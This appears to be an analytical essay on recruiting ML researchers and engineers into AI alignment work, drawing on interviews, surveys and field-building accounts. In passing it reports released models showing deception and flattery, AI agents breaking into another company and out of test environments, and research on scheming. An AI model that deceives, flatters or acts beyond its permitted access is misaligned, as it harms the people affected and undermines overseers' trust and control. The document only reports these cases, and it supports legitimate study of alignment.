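Far fewer wanted to work on the problem. Of the 55 people who answered Gates's question about this, 13 were potentially interested and three were already doing such research. About 35 were not interested, including those who worked only on the safety of present-day systems, and the other four or so gave answers that fit none of these categories. Gates tended to skip the question when people had already dismissed the arguments, to avoid annoying them, so these 55 were more sympathetic than the full group of 97. Even among them, accepting the alignment argument made almost no difference. Of those who had called it valid, 68 percent did not want to work on the problem, compared with 69 percent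 of those who hadn't. The comparison covers only 50 people, but it is evidence against the idea that researchers stay away because nobody has convinced them.

Many of their reasons were about why alignment work wasn't for them. Some had other research interests, or had little freedom in their positions to change direction. Some thought they lacked the skills, or would have little to add because they weren't at the forefront of the relevant research. Others believed that AI companies, governments or society already had the matter in hand, though in 2022 the whole field had about 300 technical people. Researchers who expect the ordinary development of AI to solve alignment along the way are also partly disagreeing that it needs separate work.

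Researchers also overlook alignment because they don't know what the work consists of. Almost all of the 13 interested people said they would need to learn more about the problem, have a more specific research question, or get some incentive to take it up. Some interviewees thought that alignment meant AI ethics. Gates's *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* suggests that researchers who were asked whether they would work on alignment understood the question more narrowly, as whether they were free to take on a project that was related to their current research and fitted their own idea of alignment. If Gates is right, these researchers need a problem close to the one they are already working on, and a general argument about the future doesn't give them one.

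The remaining reasons are disagreements with the case for alignment work. Some researchers wanted to see examples of alignment problems in current systems before considering the work. Some expected tests to catch faults before release, and some thought no one would give a powerful AI a goal that made it resist being switched off. Others said that humans have alignment problems too, so badly aligned AI might not be worse than what we already live with. Seventeen interviewees thought misuse of AI was the bigger problem, and 11 thought AI was less dangerous than other large threats to humanity.

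### What predicted interest

Gates spent more than 40 hours looking for ways to predict which researchers would respond well, and found few. The clearest predictor was whether they believed AGI would arrive. None of those who thought it never would showed interest in alignment research, and among the rest, those who expected it sooner were more interested. But Gates had asked just five or so of the 21 firm disbelievers about their interest, so this result adds little to what one would expect anyway.

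Researchers at higher-ranked universities tended to be more sympathetic to the two arguments (the correlation was −0.37, with rank 1 being the best university). Researchers with more citations were more sympathetic on average. People who worked on inference or reinforcement learning tended to accept the arguments, and people in computer vision less so, but Gates calls the comparisons between subfields chaotic and doesn't trust most of them. Those who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were slightly more sympathetic. Neither age nor working in a university rather than a company made a difference.

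Even the stronger results deserve caution. In one version of the analysis, Gates and a colleague, Maheen Shermohammed, tested 372 correlations between 31 characteristics of the interviewees and 12 measures of their answers. Seventeen were significant at the usual 5 percent level, while chance alone would produce about 19. Some of the patterns may still be real, since several of the measures overlap and a few point in the same direction as other surveys, but the list is not a reliable basis for choosing whom to approach.

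Interest during the interview also didn't predict action afterwards. None of the 13 people who had sounded interested in working on alignment later reported doing something new at work. The 12 who did report something new had either said no to working on alignment or given no answer. Gates found this strange. Perhaps people who had declined a change of career could still do something small, such as change a project they already had, while the interested ones were waiting for a research question that never came. With groups this small, the result may also be due to chance.

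The one useful sign of a lasting effect was people's own answer when asked whether they had changed their minds about anything. Gates asked this towards the end of later interviews, and 24 of the 58 who answered (41 percent) said yes. That share is too high for the whole group, because Gates avoided the question with people who seemed frustrated. But those who said yes were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49), and nobody who said no reported a new action.

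### What people who want to join say they lack

Two older surveys asked people who were already interested in AI safety. AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped newcomers into the field, ran one in early 2021, and *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* separates the responses from academia and industry. Academics wanted reading lists, overviews of the field and project ideas. People in industry asked about jobs, internships and fellowships, and how to show employers they were serious. They also worried more about funding than the academics did, which surprised the post's author. The difference makes sense because academics often have a salary or stipend that lets them choose their own research, while an engineer usually has to leave a job to do so.

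The other survey asked 61 people connected with AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, what they would do after it. Most planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship. Many intended to read more, or to begin or finish a degree. Only two said they would seek funding.

The author first described the AI Safety Support respondents as people the organisation had already worked with. Someone who had worked on the survey corrected this in the comments, saying that most were strangers and that about half probably came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. The same commenter recalled that a substantial share had unknowingly asked for help that already existed, but could only estimate the share at between 20 and 70 percent. Even if it was only 20 percent, this problem is easy to solve compared with the others. But fellowships have multiplied since 2021, and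 an applicant today is more likely to know about them and be unable to get into one.

These people lacked something to read, a specific problem to work on and a way to make a living from it, but none of them needed an argument about extinction. Gates's 13 potentially interested researchers, who had been picked at random and mostly knew little about the field, lacked much the same things.

### How highly researchers rate the work

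The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project that has polled authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest round, which was sent out in December 2024 but not published until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10 percent. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

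Seventy-two percent of the respondents wanted more or much more research on AI safety, about the same as the 70 percent in 2023. The median researcher gave a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5 percent a year earlier. Respondents disagreed about which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, with 34 percent choosing a faster pace, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the present one.

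The previous round of the survey, however, found a limit to support for alignment research. In 2023, according to *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a post on LessWrong, 41 percent of respondents called the alignment problem very important, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. A comment on the blog thezvi suggested that researchers may think alignment can't be solved, either for now or at all. Similarly, a comment in the LessWrong discussion said that a problem is important only if you have a reasonable way to attack it. Scientists do choose problems this way, which would explain why most researchers want more alignment research but few want to do it. This explanation also fits what Gates's interviewees said about needing a specific question.

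Alignment also competes for attention with other worries about AI, so researchers who want to reduce its harms may well choose to work on something else, such as deepfakes. Portfolio reports that in the newest round, 83 percent of researchers saw the spread of false information as a substantial or extreme concern for the next thirty years, and 77 percent said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, while 46 percent were worried about powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3 percent named existential risk.

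The people who answer such surveys may be more worried than those who don't. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 round may have leaned towards alarm. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it asked about extinction-like outcomes in four wordings, and that every version had a median of 5 percent or more. That is a good answer to the charge that the wording shaped the result, but it doesn't address the possibility that unconcerned researchers were less likely to respond. The surveys may also err in the other direction, because they probably under-represent researchers at frontier labs, who publish less and less at the conferences the surveys recruit from.

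### How large each group looks

Most ML researchers have now heard of alignment. In 2022, 59 percent of Gates's interviewees had never heard of it, compared with at most 33 percent of Field's respondents, and the headlines of 2026 have probably lowered the share further.

The group that has heard of alignment but doesn't know what the work involves is harder to measure, because the surveys covered concepts and not what alignment researchers do day to day. In Field's survey, 47 percent knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, 20 percent knew a little about it, and an unknown share of the other 33 percent had heard only the name. By that measure, the group includes between a fifth and a half of researchers. It is probably larger, since someone can explain the alignment problem without knowing that there are jobs in testing models for it.

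In 2022, researchers were probably as likely to accept the alignment argument but decline to work on it as to reject the argument. Of the 55 interviewees who accepted it, about 25 said they would not work on alignment, which is a quarter of everyone Gates interviewed. Another 18 or so accepted the argument but have no clear answer on record about working on it. If they had declined at the same rate, the share of all interviewees who accepted the argument but declined the work would be nearly two fifths. Some of these people will have had excellent reasons. If a tenured specialist in medical imaging declines because she likes her work, for example, outreach has not failed.

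The share who are unpersuaded is also around two fifths, or was when these studies were done. Forty of the 95 interviewees who responded to the alignment argument never accepted it, and 43 percent of Field's respondents thought that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. In AI Impacts' larger survey, 28 percent did not support more safety research, which may be a better estimate of how many would refuse any work of this kind. These groups overlap, and the shares add up to more than 100 percent. A researcher who hasn't heard of alignment may disagree with it once they do, and Gates met people who changed position within the hour.

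### What has changed since 2022

Several of the reasons that Gates recorded have become weaker. In 2022 a researcher could ask for an example of an alignment problem in a current system and not get a very good one. Since then developers have found deception and flattery in released models, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company. AGI also looks closer. In 2022 AI Impacts' respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. Two years later respondents put the date at 2042. This may increase interest in alignment if Gates was right that researchers come to believe in AGI before they take an interest in alignment, though 42 percent of Field's respondents still thought AGI was too far away to worry about.

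Evidence from autumn 2026 points the same way but is limited. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article on the poll, reports that nearly 40 percent wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Of those polled, 22 percent thought AGI already existed and only 4 percent thought it impossible, whereas 22 percent of Gates's interviewees had said it would never come. This comparison overstates the change, because Gates's definition was stricter, requiring a system that could replace every human job. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey, possibly the same one, in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

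Researchers can want other people to slow down without wanting to change their own research. No one seems to have recently asked a question like Gates's about whether researchers would do alignment work themselves, so we don't know whether the figure has risen from 13 in 55.

The larger gap in the evidence concerns engineers outside ML. Gates, Field and AI Impacts all drew their samples mainly from conference papers, and security specialists, infrastructure engineers, statisticians and psychologists rarely write for NeurIPS. The 89 people from industry who told AI Safety Support in 2021 what would help them had sought out a survey about AI safety, and the laid-off technology workers who talked to Jen in 2026 had volunteered for a call, so both groups were already curious. A network engineer was probably less likely to know of alignment in 2022 than a computer vision researcher, whose conferences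 had papers on it. ML researchers' answers may also be a poor guide to which reasons matter most to engineers. An ML researcher who says no to alignment work usually has a research programme to protect, but an engineer in a company may have none and may simply never have seen a job advertisement that described her.

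## Do the field's own habits keep outsiders away?

Alignment researchers have built many of their own channels for publishing, recruiting and raising money, so a statistician or a security engineer can have a long career without coming across them. Transformer, a news site about AI, described these habits at length in late 2025, relying mostly on interviews and anecdotes. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), long a dominant donor to AI safety, so the criticism comes from a publication with close ties to the field. Academics have also counted papers and collaborations, which provides stronger evidence for a few of the points.

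### Where the work appears

Most ML researchers keep up with their field through conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML and through preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Some alignment researchers publish mainly, or at least first, on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. New members of the Alignment Forum have to earn the trust of existing members, for example by posting good alignment work on LessWrong. The Forum's moderators say that doing alignment research for a living is not enough.

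Academics who find these sites may also dislike the other material on them. LessWrong hosts posts on many other topics, including transhumanism, the idea of using technology to overcome human limits. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal who works on alignment, has written there that some of the site's unsupported claims make established researchers think its users are very sure of things they know little about.

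In *Publish or perish* (2023), Krueger urged alignment researchers to make their work legible to universities. According to Transformer, researchers outside academia tend to give him three reasons for not publishing at ML conferences: everyone they want to talk to already works with them, they don't know how to write ML papers, and they are too busy and nobody wants to. The first reason is circular, because they can hardly want to talk to a complexity theorist they have never heard of. Some readers disagreed with Krueger. One leaned towards thinking that the community already spends too much effort on ML researchers, because alignment researchers with university jobs talk to them all the time. Another, who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong, thought other sciences should copy LessWrong, because readers criticise blog posts in public, while experts discuss journal articles in private.

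Vocabulary is a further obstacle. The forums use unfamiliar terms, and a new name for a familiar subject can also mislead people. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) point out in *AI Safety for Everyone* that researchers have studied the insides of neural networks since the rise of deep learning, often under the name of explainable AI. Alignment researchers call their version mechanistic interpretability. Some specialists in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, complained that newcomers to this work ignore the usual conferences and so rediscover known methods. One reader of the Transformer article thought the field explains itself badly to the public, with raw technical papers and abstract calculations about billions of future lives.

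Frontier labs are also hard to see into, because around 2022 companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what their staff could publish. One former OpenAI employee, who asked for anonymity, described policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers for anything unflattering, and said this affected which projects people took on. That account covers only one company.

Even researchers who study the field have trouble finding its work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared papers on AI safety with papers on AI ethics, which studies harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions. For ethics, they could take every paper from two conferences, but AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they started from an earlier collection of papers and added work from 35 labs and individual researchers.

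Safety research also appears in conference proceedings, not only on forums. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 2,874 papers purely on safety, and 9,634 people who had written on safety but not on ethics. That is about sixteen times the 600 full-time technical researchers in the 2025 headcount. The comparison is loose, because the search also covered neighbouring topics such as the security of AI systems, and about 87 percent of these people had written only one such paper. Many were probably students who have moved on. Still, everyone in this group has done such work at least once, which makes them easier to approach than people who have never thought about it.

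### Hiring, geography and money

Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that taking on someone he knows is much easier, because he has to check "a random person from the internet" first. Connections can also span several organisations. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, began as a project of another safety non-profit. Its founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. None of this is improper, but an engineer with no acquaintances in the field starts at a disadvantage. The Transformer article gives no figure for how many jobs go to acquaintances.

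Many of these people live near each other, in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. The article claims that it is hard to find a safety researcher in the Bay Area without a handful of close friends, colleagues and lovers in the same office or at a frontier lab. News of an opening travels quickly in such a group, and so do opinions about which research is worthwhile.

Much of the field's money comes from donors with ties to the effective altruism movement, which took up AI risk when few other donors cared. Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly chapter, describes donors concerned with extreme risks from AI as unusually focused on technical problems rather than social ones, so a mathematician can expect a warmer reception than a sociologist.

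The field may be becoming less dependent on these donors. *A genealogy of AI safety*, one person's dataset of grants and events up to June 2026, concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, led by Britain's AI Security Institute. That conclusion is shaky, though governments have certainly become large funders. The dataset records about $335 million in individual grants from 2024 to mid-2026, with governments giving the largest part. But Coefficient Giving's $205 million alone would be 61 percent of that total, so the dataset must either miss many of Coefficient Giving's grants or define the field more narrowly.

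### AI safety as a community

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues call the field an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own methods of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. In their view, the community uses the same activities to recruit people and produce knowledge, and it fuses its moral convictions with its claims about the world.

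They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student whose path, they say, approximates a real one. She worries about the ethics of her subject, joins a student society, reads *Superintelligence*, and finds the forums. She then takes a job building language models and reads safety research on the forums in her spare time. This path suits someone young, with time for a student society and no career to give up, and a 40-year-old engineer would need a different one. The study interprets what the community does without counting how many people the community attracts or puts off.

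Someone posted the abstract and introduction on LessWrong, where they drew three comments, none of which discussed the argument. One reader found the text hard to read and could not find its main point, the poster apologised for the confusion, and the third comment was about formatting. Academic prose can evidently be as hard for outsiders to follow as the forums' own writing.

### The split between safety and ethics

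AI ethics ought to be a good place to recruit, because its researchers know how to audit a system for bias and study the people it affects. But safety and ethics researchers seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers on safety or ethics, and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. Chains of at most five co-authorship links connected 16.9 percent of the pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled at random.

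These results show a weaker divide than the headline figure suggests. By the study's classification, 51 percent of these authors had used terms from both fields in their papers. Roytburg and Miller stress that 58 percent of the shortest links between the two sides run through the best-connected 1 percent of authors. But that figure would be about 53 percent with shuffled labels, so it mostly reflects the fact that a few people in any science have a great many coauthors.

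Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score how far each of 3,536 papers engaged with the other field. They classified 95.4 percent as "disengagement." Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 acknowledged the other side while keeping to their own agenda, 59 tried to connect the two, and 32 attacked it. Papers on ethics were more likely to attack. The paper describes disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the 95.4 percent may also include papers with narrow topics, because this kind of score cannot tell the two apart. A paper about a faster way to detect jailbreaks, for example, has no reason to discuss biased lending.

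Roytburg and Miller trace the split to two complaints. Ethics researchers object that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms and diverts money and talent. Safety researchers and engineers reply that ethics researchers often ask for things like "justice" without saying what anyone should change in a model.

The most recent evidence comes from *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 93 researchers who do technical work, social research or both, and interviewed 17 of them. It asked about research with human participants, such as experiments, interviews and fieldwork, which are the methods psychologists would bring to alignment. Researchers with a technical background collaborated across disciplines less than the others. They also valued studies of people less than the social researchers did, but the study estimates that they still preferred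 them to purely computational methods for dangers that were both serious and close.

Practical obstacles mattered more than prejudice. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 4 (a large effect), lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, while a preference for not doing such research averaged 1.3. One interviewee lost a grant and had to abandon a $300,000 study. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Some interviewees also described prejudice. A doctoral student said their supervisor wanted only better benchmark scores, so the student slipped other work into a thesis that looked like ordinary AI research. A theorist feared that colleagues would dismiss studies of people as "woman" research.

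Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which tries to bring the two fields together. Their respondents were therefore probably friendlier to such work than most, so the true gap may be wider. One interviewee found even that conference's attempts to bridge the fields superficial.

### Does talk of extinction put people off?

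Some critics think the field would attract more people if it talked less about human extinction. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that framing safety around extinction may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public into thinking that safety is only about extinction, and lead people who doubt predictions of extinction to resist safety measures.

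To show how much other work there is, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases of scientific literature in November 2023, added papers that influential work cited, and narrowed the results to 383 relevant papers. They sorted the risks in these papers into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, which covers models that fail on corrupted or unusual data. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which covers systems that resist correction, among other problems, and includes the few papers that discuss extinction directly. They conclude that AI safety continues the kind of work that engineers have long done on aircraft and nuclear power stations.

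This result is partly due to the review's method. The review searched for words such as "safe", "robust" and "align" in connection with AI, which brings in much research on making classifiers reliable. It also left out the forums, where talk of extinction is most common. The review does show that an engineer can work on AI safety without holding any view about extinction. But it didn't ask anyone whether the framing had put them off, so it didn't test the claim that the framing excludes people.

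The evidence that the field's own habits keep outsiders away is anecdotal. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' wariness of the field to "suspicion you have about someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* describes a similar distaste among people who watch from afar and see a well-funded industry run by effective altruists. Its author once felt this way but changed his mind after seeing up close how few people were doing the work.

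The extinction argument has also drawn many people into the field. Transformer reports that many of today's most prominent researchers credit their decision to join to the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, including his essays on existential risk and a work of Harry Potter fan fiction. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation. The argument also brought in the field's early donors. Presenting the field only as reliability engineering for AI might make it less appealing to people who want to work on the most important problem they can find.

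Both sides are probably right about some people, but not the same people. Successful recruits naturally speak well of whatever recruited them, and researchers who stayed away left no testimonials. Gates's interviews suggested that the argument may have little effect on most ML researchers either way. What an employer calls the work may matter more. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) considers a simple definition, on which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety, and argues that it conflicts with how the field's own researchers and organisations talk. A fraud specialist using that definition would think she belongs in the field, but might change her mind after reading a few organisations' websites.

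### The case for a small circle

Insiders defend the field's habit of avoiding journals mainly on grounds of speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people who expect AGI within two years may not want to spend their time writing. Peer review in computer science has also got worse, and ICML has condemned reviewers who leave the job to ChatGPT. ML researchers in general now rely on preprints, so alignment researchers are not unusual in this.

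Speed is a good reason to put results online before a conference accepts them, but not to put them only on a forum, because a preprint, once written, can go online just as quickly. Altair saves time by hiring people he already knows, and for a small team that may be the right decision. But the field is short of experienced people, and after years of hiring from the same circle, it is likely to find the people it lacks outside that circle.

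A small circle also makes mistakes harder to notice. In 2025 a group of researchers warned that studies of scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, risked repeating the errors of the scientists who tried to teach language to apes about 50 years ago. Specialists in animal behaviour know those errors well, but few of them read LessWrong. Most of the scheming papers came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected powerful AI soon, and the group thought these authors might read too much into what they saw.

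### How universities have changed

Krueger says most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments and says universities have no trouble finding students for it. Applications to the MATS fellowship rose about twentyfold in three years.

Preprint counts support them. *A genealogy of AI safety* estimates that preprints on mechanistic interpretability rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. Those on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Alignment researchers helped develop that method, and it spread so widely that most people who use it no longer think of it as safety work. Both counts depend on keyword searches, and AI research overall also grew quickly in those years.

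Universities still can't afford to train frontier models. Krueger says many researchers believe they have to join a company to work on the best models, although some company employees report having little more access than academics do. Even so, a professor who once avoided alignment now has students asking to work on it, while an infrastructure engineer at a bank is unlikely to hear about it from her colleagues.

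## Which arguments and personal approaches reach technical people?

Field-builders have mostly chosen their arguments by instinct, giving newcomers whatever once persuaded the field-builders themselves. Vael Gates was one of the few to test arguments. Gates's interviews had shown that researchers could accept the alignment argument without wanting to work on the problem. In 2022, Gates and the ML researcher Collin Burns asked other ML researchers to rate a set of introductions to AI safety.

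### Eight introductions

Gates and Burns drew authors at random from the papers that three leading ML conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, had accepted in 2021. They paid them to work through a survey that took about five hours and contained eight essays and talks. Twenty-eight people completed it. Each of them went through all eight pieces in a set order and scored every piece from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. Gates and Burns combined the three scores into a ranking, from most to least preferred:

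1. Jacob Steinhardt, an ML professor at Berkeley: the opening posts of *More Is Different for AI* (2022), which argue that models can behave in new ways once they get big enough.
2. Gates: a talk on the 97 interviews (2022), which goes through the alignment argument and researchers' replies to it.
3. Sam Bowman, then a professor at New York University: an essay (2022) on why researchers in natural language processing should engage with safety.
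4. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI: answers to frequent arguments about alignment (2021).
5. Stuart Russell, the textbook author: *Of Myths and Moonshine* (2014), a short essay on the danger of capable machines with badly chosen goals.
6. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI: a talk (2019) that divides alignment into smaller problems.
7. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the funder now called Coefficient Giving: *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021).
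8. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the same funder: a talk (2021) on how advanced AI might seek power, and how that could end in catastrophe.

Gates and Burns treated Gates's and Bowman's pieces as roughly tied, and Schulman's and Russell's too. Steinhardt's came first on all three scales. Cotra's essay did about as well as Schulman's and Russell's pieces on informativeness, but readers agreed with it less, so some of them probably learned something from an argument they did not accept.

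In their written comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and to hear from other AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear or extinction, and several wanted realism instead of speculation. The pieces by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith ranked lowest, although effective altruists think highly of them. Gates and Burns concluded that material the community likes may not work on ML researchers, and called for more short technical primers, more lists of problems that ML researchers could start on at once, and more published papers to share.

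Gates also judged from the answers that two of the 28 people were highly interested in alignment by the end and six were fairly interested, while two or three seemed annoyed. Gates wanted a better ratio before sending the survey to more people. The money was running out in any case, because it came from a fund tied to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022.

### The name on the essay

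One reader of the results said the complaints were typical of how people respond to unknown authors. People call a stranger's claim speculative and ask for evidence, the reader argued, but find the same claim thought-provoking when it comes from someone they respect. The reader suggested repeating the study with the authors' names swapped, so that Cotra's essay appeared to be by a well-known ML researcher. Gates agreed that an author's standing probably matters a great deal, but did not expect to have the time, money or enough willing researchers to run the test.

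The ranking only partly supports this objection. Steinhardt, Bowman and Schulman were all established in ML, and Cotra and Carlsmith were not. But Russell, who was better known than any of them, came fifth, and Christiano, who had helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings, came sixth. Gates, who was not an AI researcher, came second, but that result is hard to interpret because the participants had been emailing with Gates, who had not yet paid them.

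Other readers doubted that the scores measured the right thing. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claims about extinction, so an ML researcher can agree with them without changing any opinion about AI risk. One reader noted that an article on an unrelated topic could have won. Another guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt and carry on as before, while someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment is a real subfield and what its basic arguments are. Gates replied that there was no data on this.

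A larger experiment could answer both objections. The researchers would need to vary the text and the name separately, give each participant only one text, and ask about the participant's views before and after. Swapping names would mean lying to people, and some would recognise the text or look it up. It would be simpler to show half of the readers the real author and the other half no author, then compare. The number of people it takes depends on the size of the effect. For a reasonable chance (80 percent) of detecting a difference of δ points between two groups whose scores have a standard deviation of σ, each group needs about

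n = 16σ² / δ²

people. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a famous name adds half a point. Then n is 16 × 2.25 / 0.25 = 144, or 288 people for the two groups, about ten times as many as Gates and Burns had. The same 288 could also compare two texts, if half of each group read one and half the other. But it would take about four times as many to find out whether a name helps one text half a point more than it helps the other, which is what a field-builder choosing a messenger would want to know.

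Nobody seems to have run such a study, and Field's reading experiment was too small to substitute for one. The eight pieces that Gates and Burns tested all predate ChatGPT. A researcher who called Cotra's argument speculative in 2022 might judge it differently now that agents have broken out of their test environments, so the ranking is a better guide to what ML researchers dislike in a text than to which text to send them today.

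Some readers also disagreed about whether to optimise the message at all. One suggested starting with claims that researchers already find natural and giving them some months to think about the implications before raising extinction. Another found this alarming because the technique would work equally well for a false conclusion. The first reader replied that the arguments would all be true, and that he would be happy for someone who thinks AI is harmless to approach him in the same way. Even if everyone is honest, a researcher who joins because of a gentle introduction may go on to work on the milder version of the problem it presented.

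### Conversations with academics

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research came to similar conclusions from discussing AI safety with 100 to 200 academics, depending on what counts as a conversation, while he was a master's and then a doctoral student in Tübingen. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) describes individual chats, talks to research groups, and a poster inviting questions that he took to two gatherings of about 150 and 200 doctoral students in ML. He relied on his own impressions of how these conversations went and did not tally the outcomes.

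Most people were more open than he had expected, but they took him less seriously when he began with extinction. He is similarly sceptical of claims that nuclear power plants or fertiliser will end civilisation, because he can't think of a detailed mechanism. People who know of no mechanism for AI assume that the speaker wants attention. He did better when he began with a technical problem, for example that nobody can see inside these models, or that they fail on data unlike their training data. It was often enough to ask people to consider how good GPT-3 was, imagine a similar system ten years later, and say what could go wrong if nobody understood or controlled it.

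Gates's talk complicates the advice to avoid discussing extinction. It dealt with alignment and existential risk throughout, and researchers still ranked it second. Gates also reported what 97 of their peers had said about those arguments, including their objections, which may have made the concern seem less peculiar to the speaker. Extinction may be a poor topic to open with but an acceptable one once a speaker has earned some trust. Hobbhahn found something similar and discussed extinction when people asked.

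He also learned to connect safety to each person's existing work. He suggested reward design, or inferring people's goals from their behaviour, to those in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from rewards. He suggested interpretability to those who worked on neural networks. He followed up with papers because doctoral students and postdocs tended to take preprints seriously, even without peer review, but not blog posts. Several of the academics also taught him something, mostly by pointing him to research on interpretability and robustness that he had not known about.

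The professors and postdocs Hobbhahn met were the quickest to dismiss the problem, though he spoke to only a handful of professors. He suggests this was because their standing depends on their present field, he was much junior to them, and they had watched earlier waves of enthusiasm for AI collapse. One reader, whose father works near ML researchers, thought those collapses explained most of it. Gates's interviews don't show the same pattern, so Hobbhahn's difficulty may have had more to do with a student lecturing a professor than with professors' opinions.

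Replying to him, an academic who had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 faculty members over six years added that politics affects which risks people respond to. Left-leaning colleagues were more interested in biased algorithms and the concentration of power, and libertarians in censorship and military misuse. Conservatives, who tend to see civilisation as fragile, were surprisingly receptive to talk of extinction. Many of the faculty members had first encountered the subject in science fiction films, and he found it more useful to start from a film they liked than to dismiss it.

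### Agreement without a change of work

Hobbhahn's most important finding is that people who agreed with him rarely did anything differently. Many accepted that AI safety was a very large problem and asked how they could contribute, but continued with their research after hearing his answer. Some described their existing topic in a way that made it sound like safety, which Hobbhahn admits he once did himself. When a reader objected that this didn't sound like wanting to contribute, he replied that it takes time, and that some people considered a more substantial change after he politely pointed out what they were doing.

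He blames incentives more than insincerity. A doctoral student needs publications for the degree and more of them for the next job, and in 2022 many academics still regarded alignment as too abstract or not serious. From the student's point of view, advice to drop a half-finished thesis for alignment is unreasonable, however strong the argument about AI. People often cared most about whether they could combine safety with an academic career, and it helped to name professors who had done so.

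Gates's interviews had produced similar evidence. The finding also changes what a conversation can reasonably aim for. Hobbhahn stopped trying to convince people and began to explain why some researchers work on safety and describe a few realistic ways into the field. He found that people argued more freely when he wasn't trying to persuade them, and that he listened better when he treated his own view as a working hypothesis. Even listeners who never change fields will review papers, teach students and sit on funding committees, and Hobbhahn suspects that it matters a good deal whether they find alignment reasonable or absurd.

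That benefit is plausible but almost impossible to count. Hobbhahn knows of people who entered AI safety because of conversations with him, but he doesn't say how many, so his success rate can't be compared with that of other kinds of outreach.

### Arkose's calls

Gates founded Arkose, a non-profit, to offer such conversations to mid-career ML professionals in one-to-one calls. Its advisers spoke to 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. Arkose's *Offering AI safety support calls for ML professionals* gives this mid-career focus as a key difference from 80,000 Hours' general career advice. A grant of $683,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, paid for nearly all of Arkose's work. Gates handed over to Victoria Brook in mid-2024 and went to lead community work at FAR.AI, a non-profit that does safety research and runs workshops.

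Each week Arkose emailed between 200 and 500 people from a database of ML professionals, inviting them to book a call. It chose people with papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR who seemed most likely to benefit. About 2.3 percent responded. These emails led to 179 of the 311 calls, and the rest came through referrals and applications. Even at 200 emails a week for about 80 weeks, Arkose would have sent 16,000 emails, or roughly 90 for each call that came from them.

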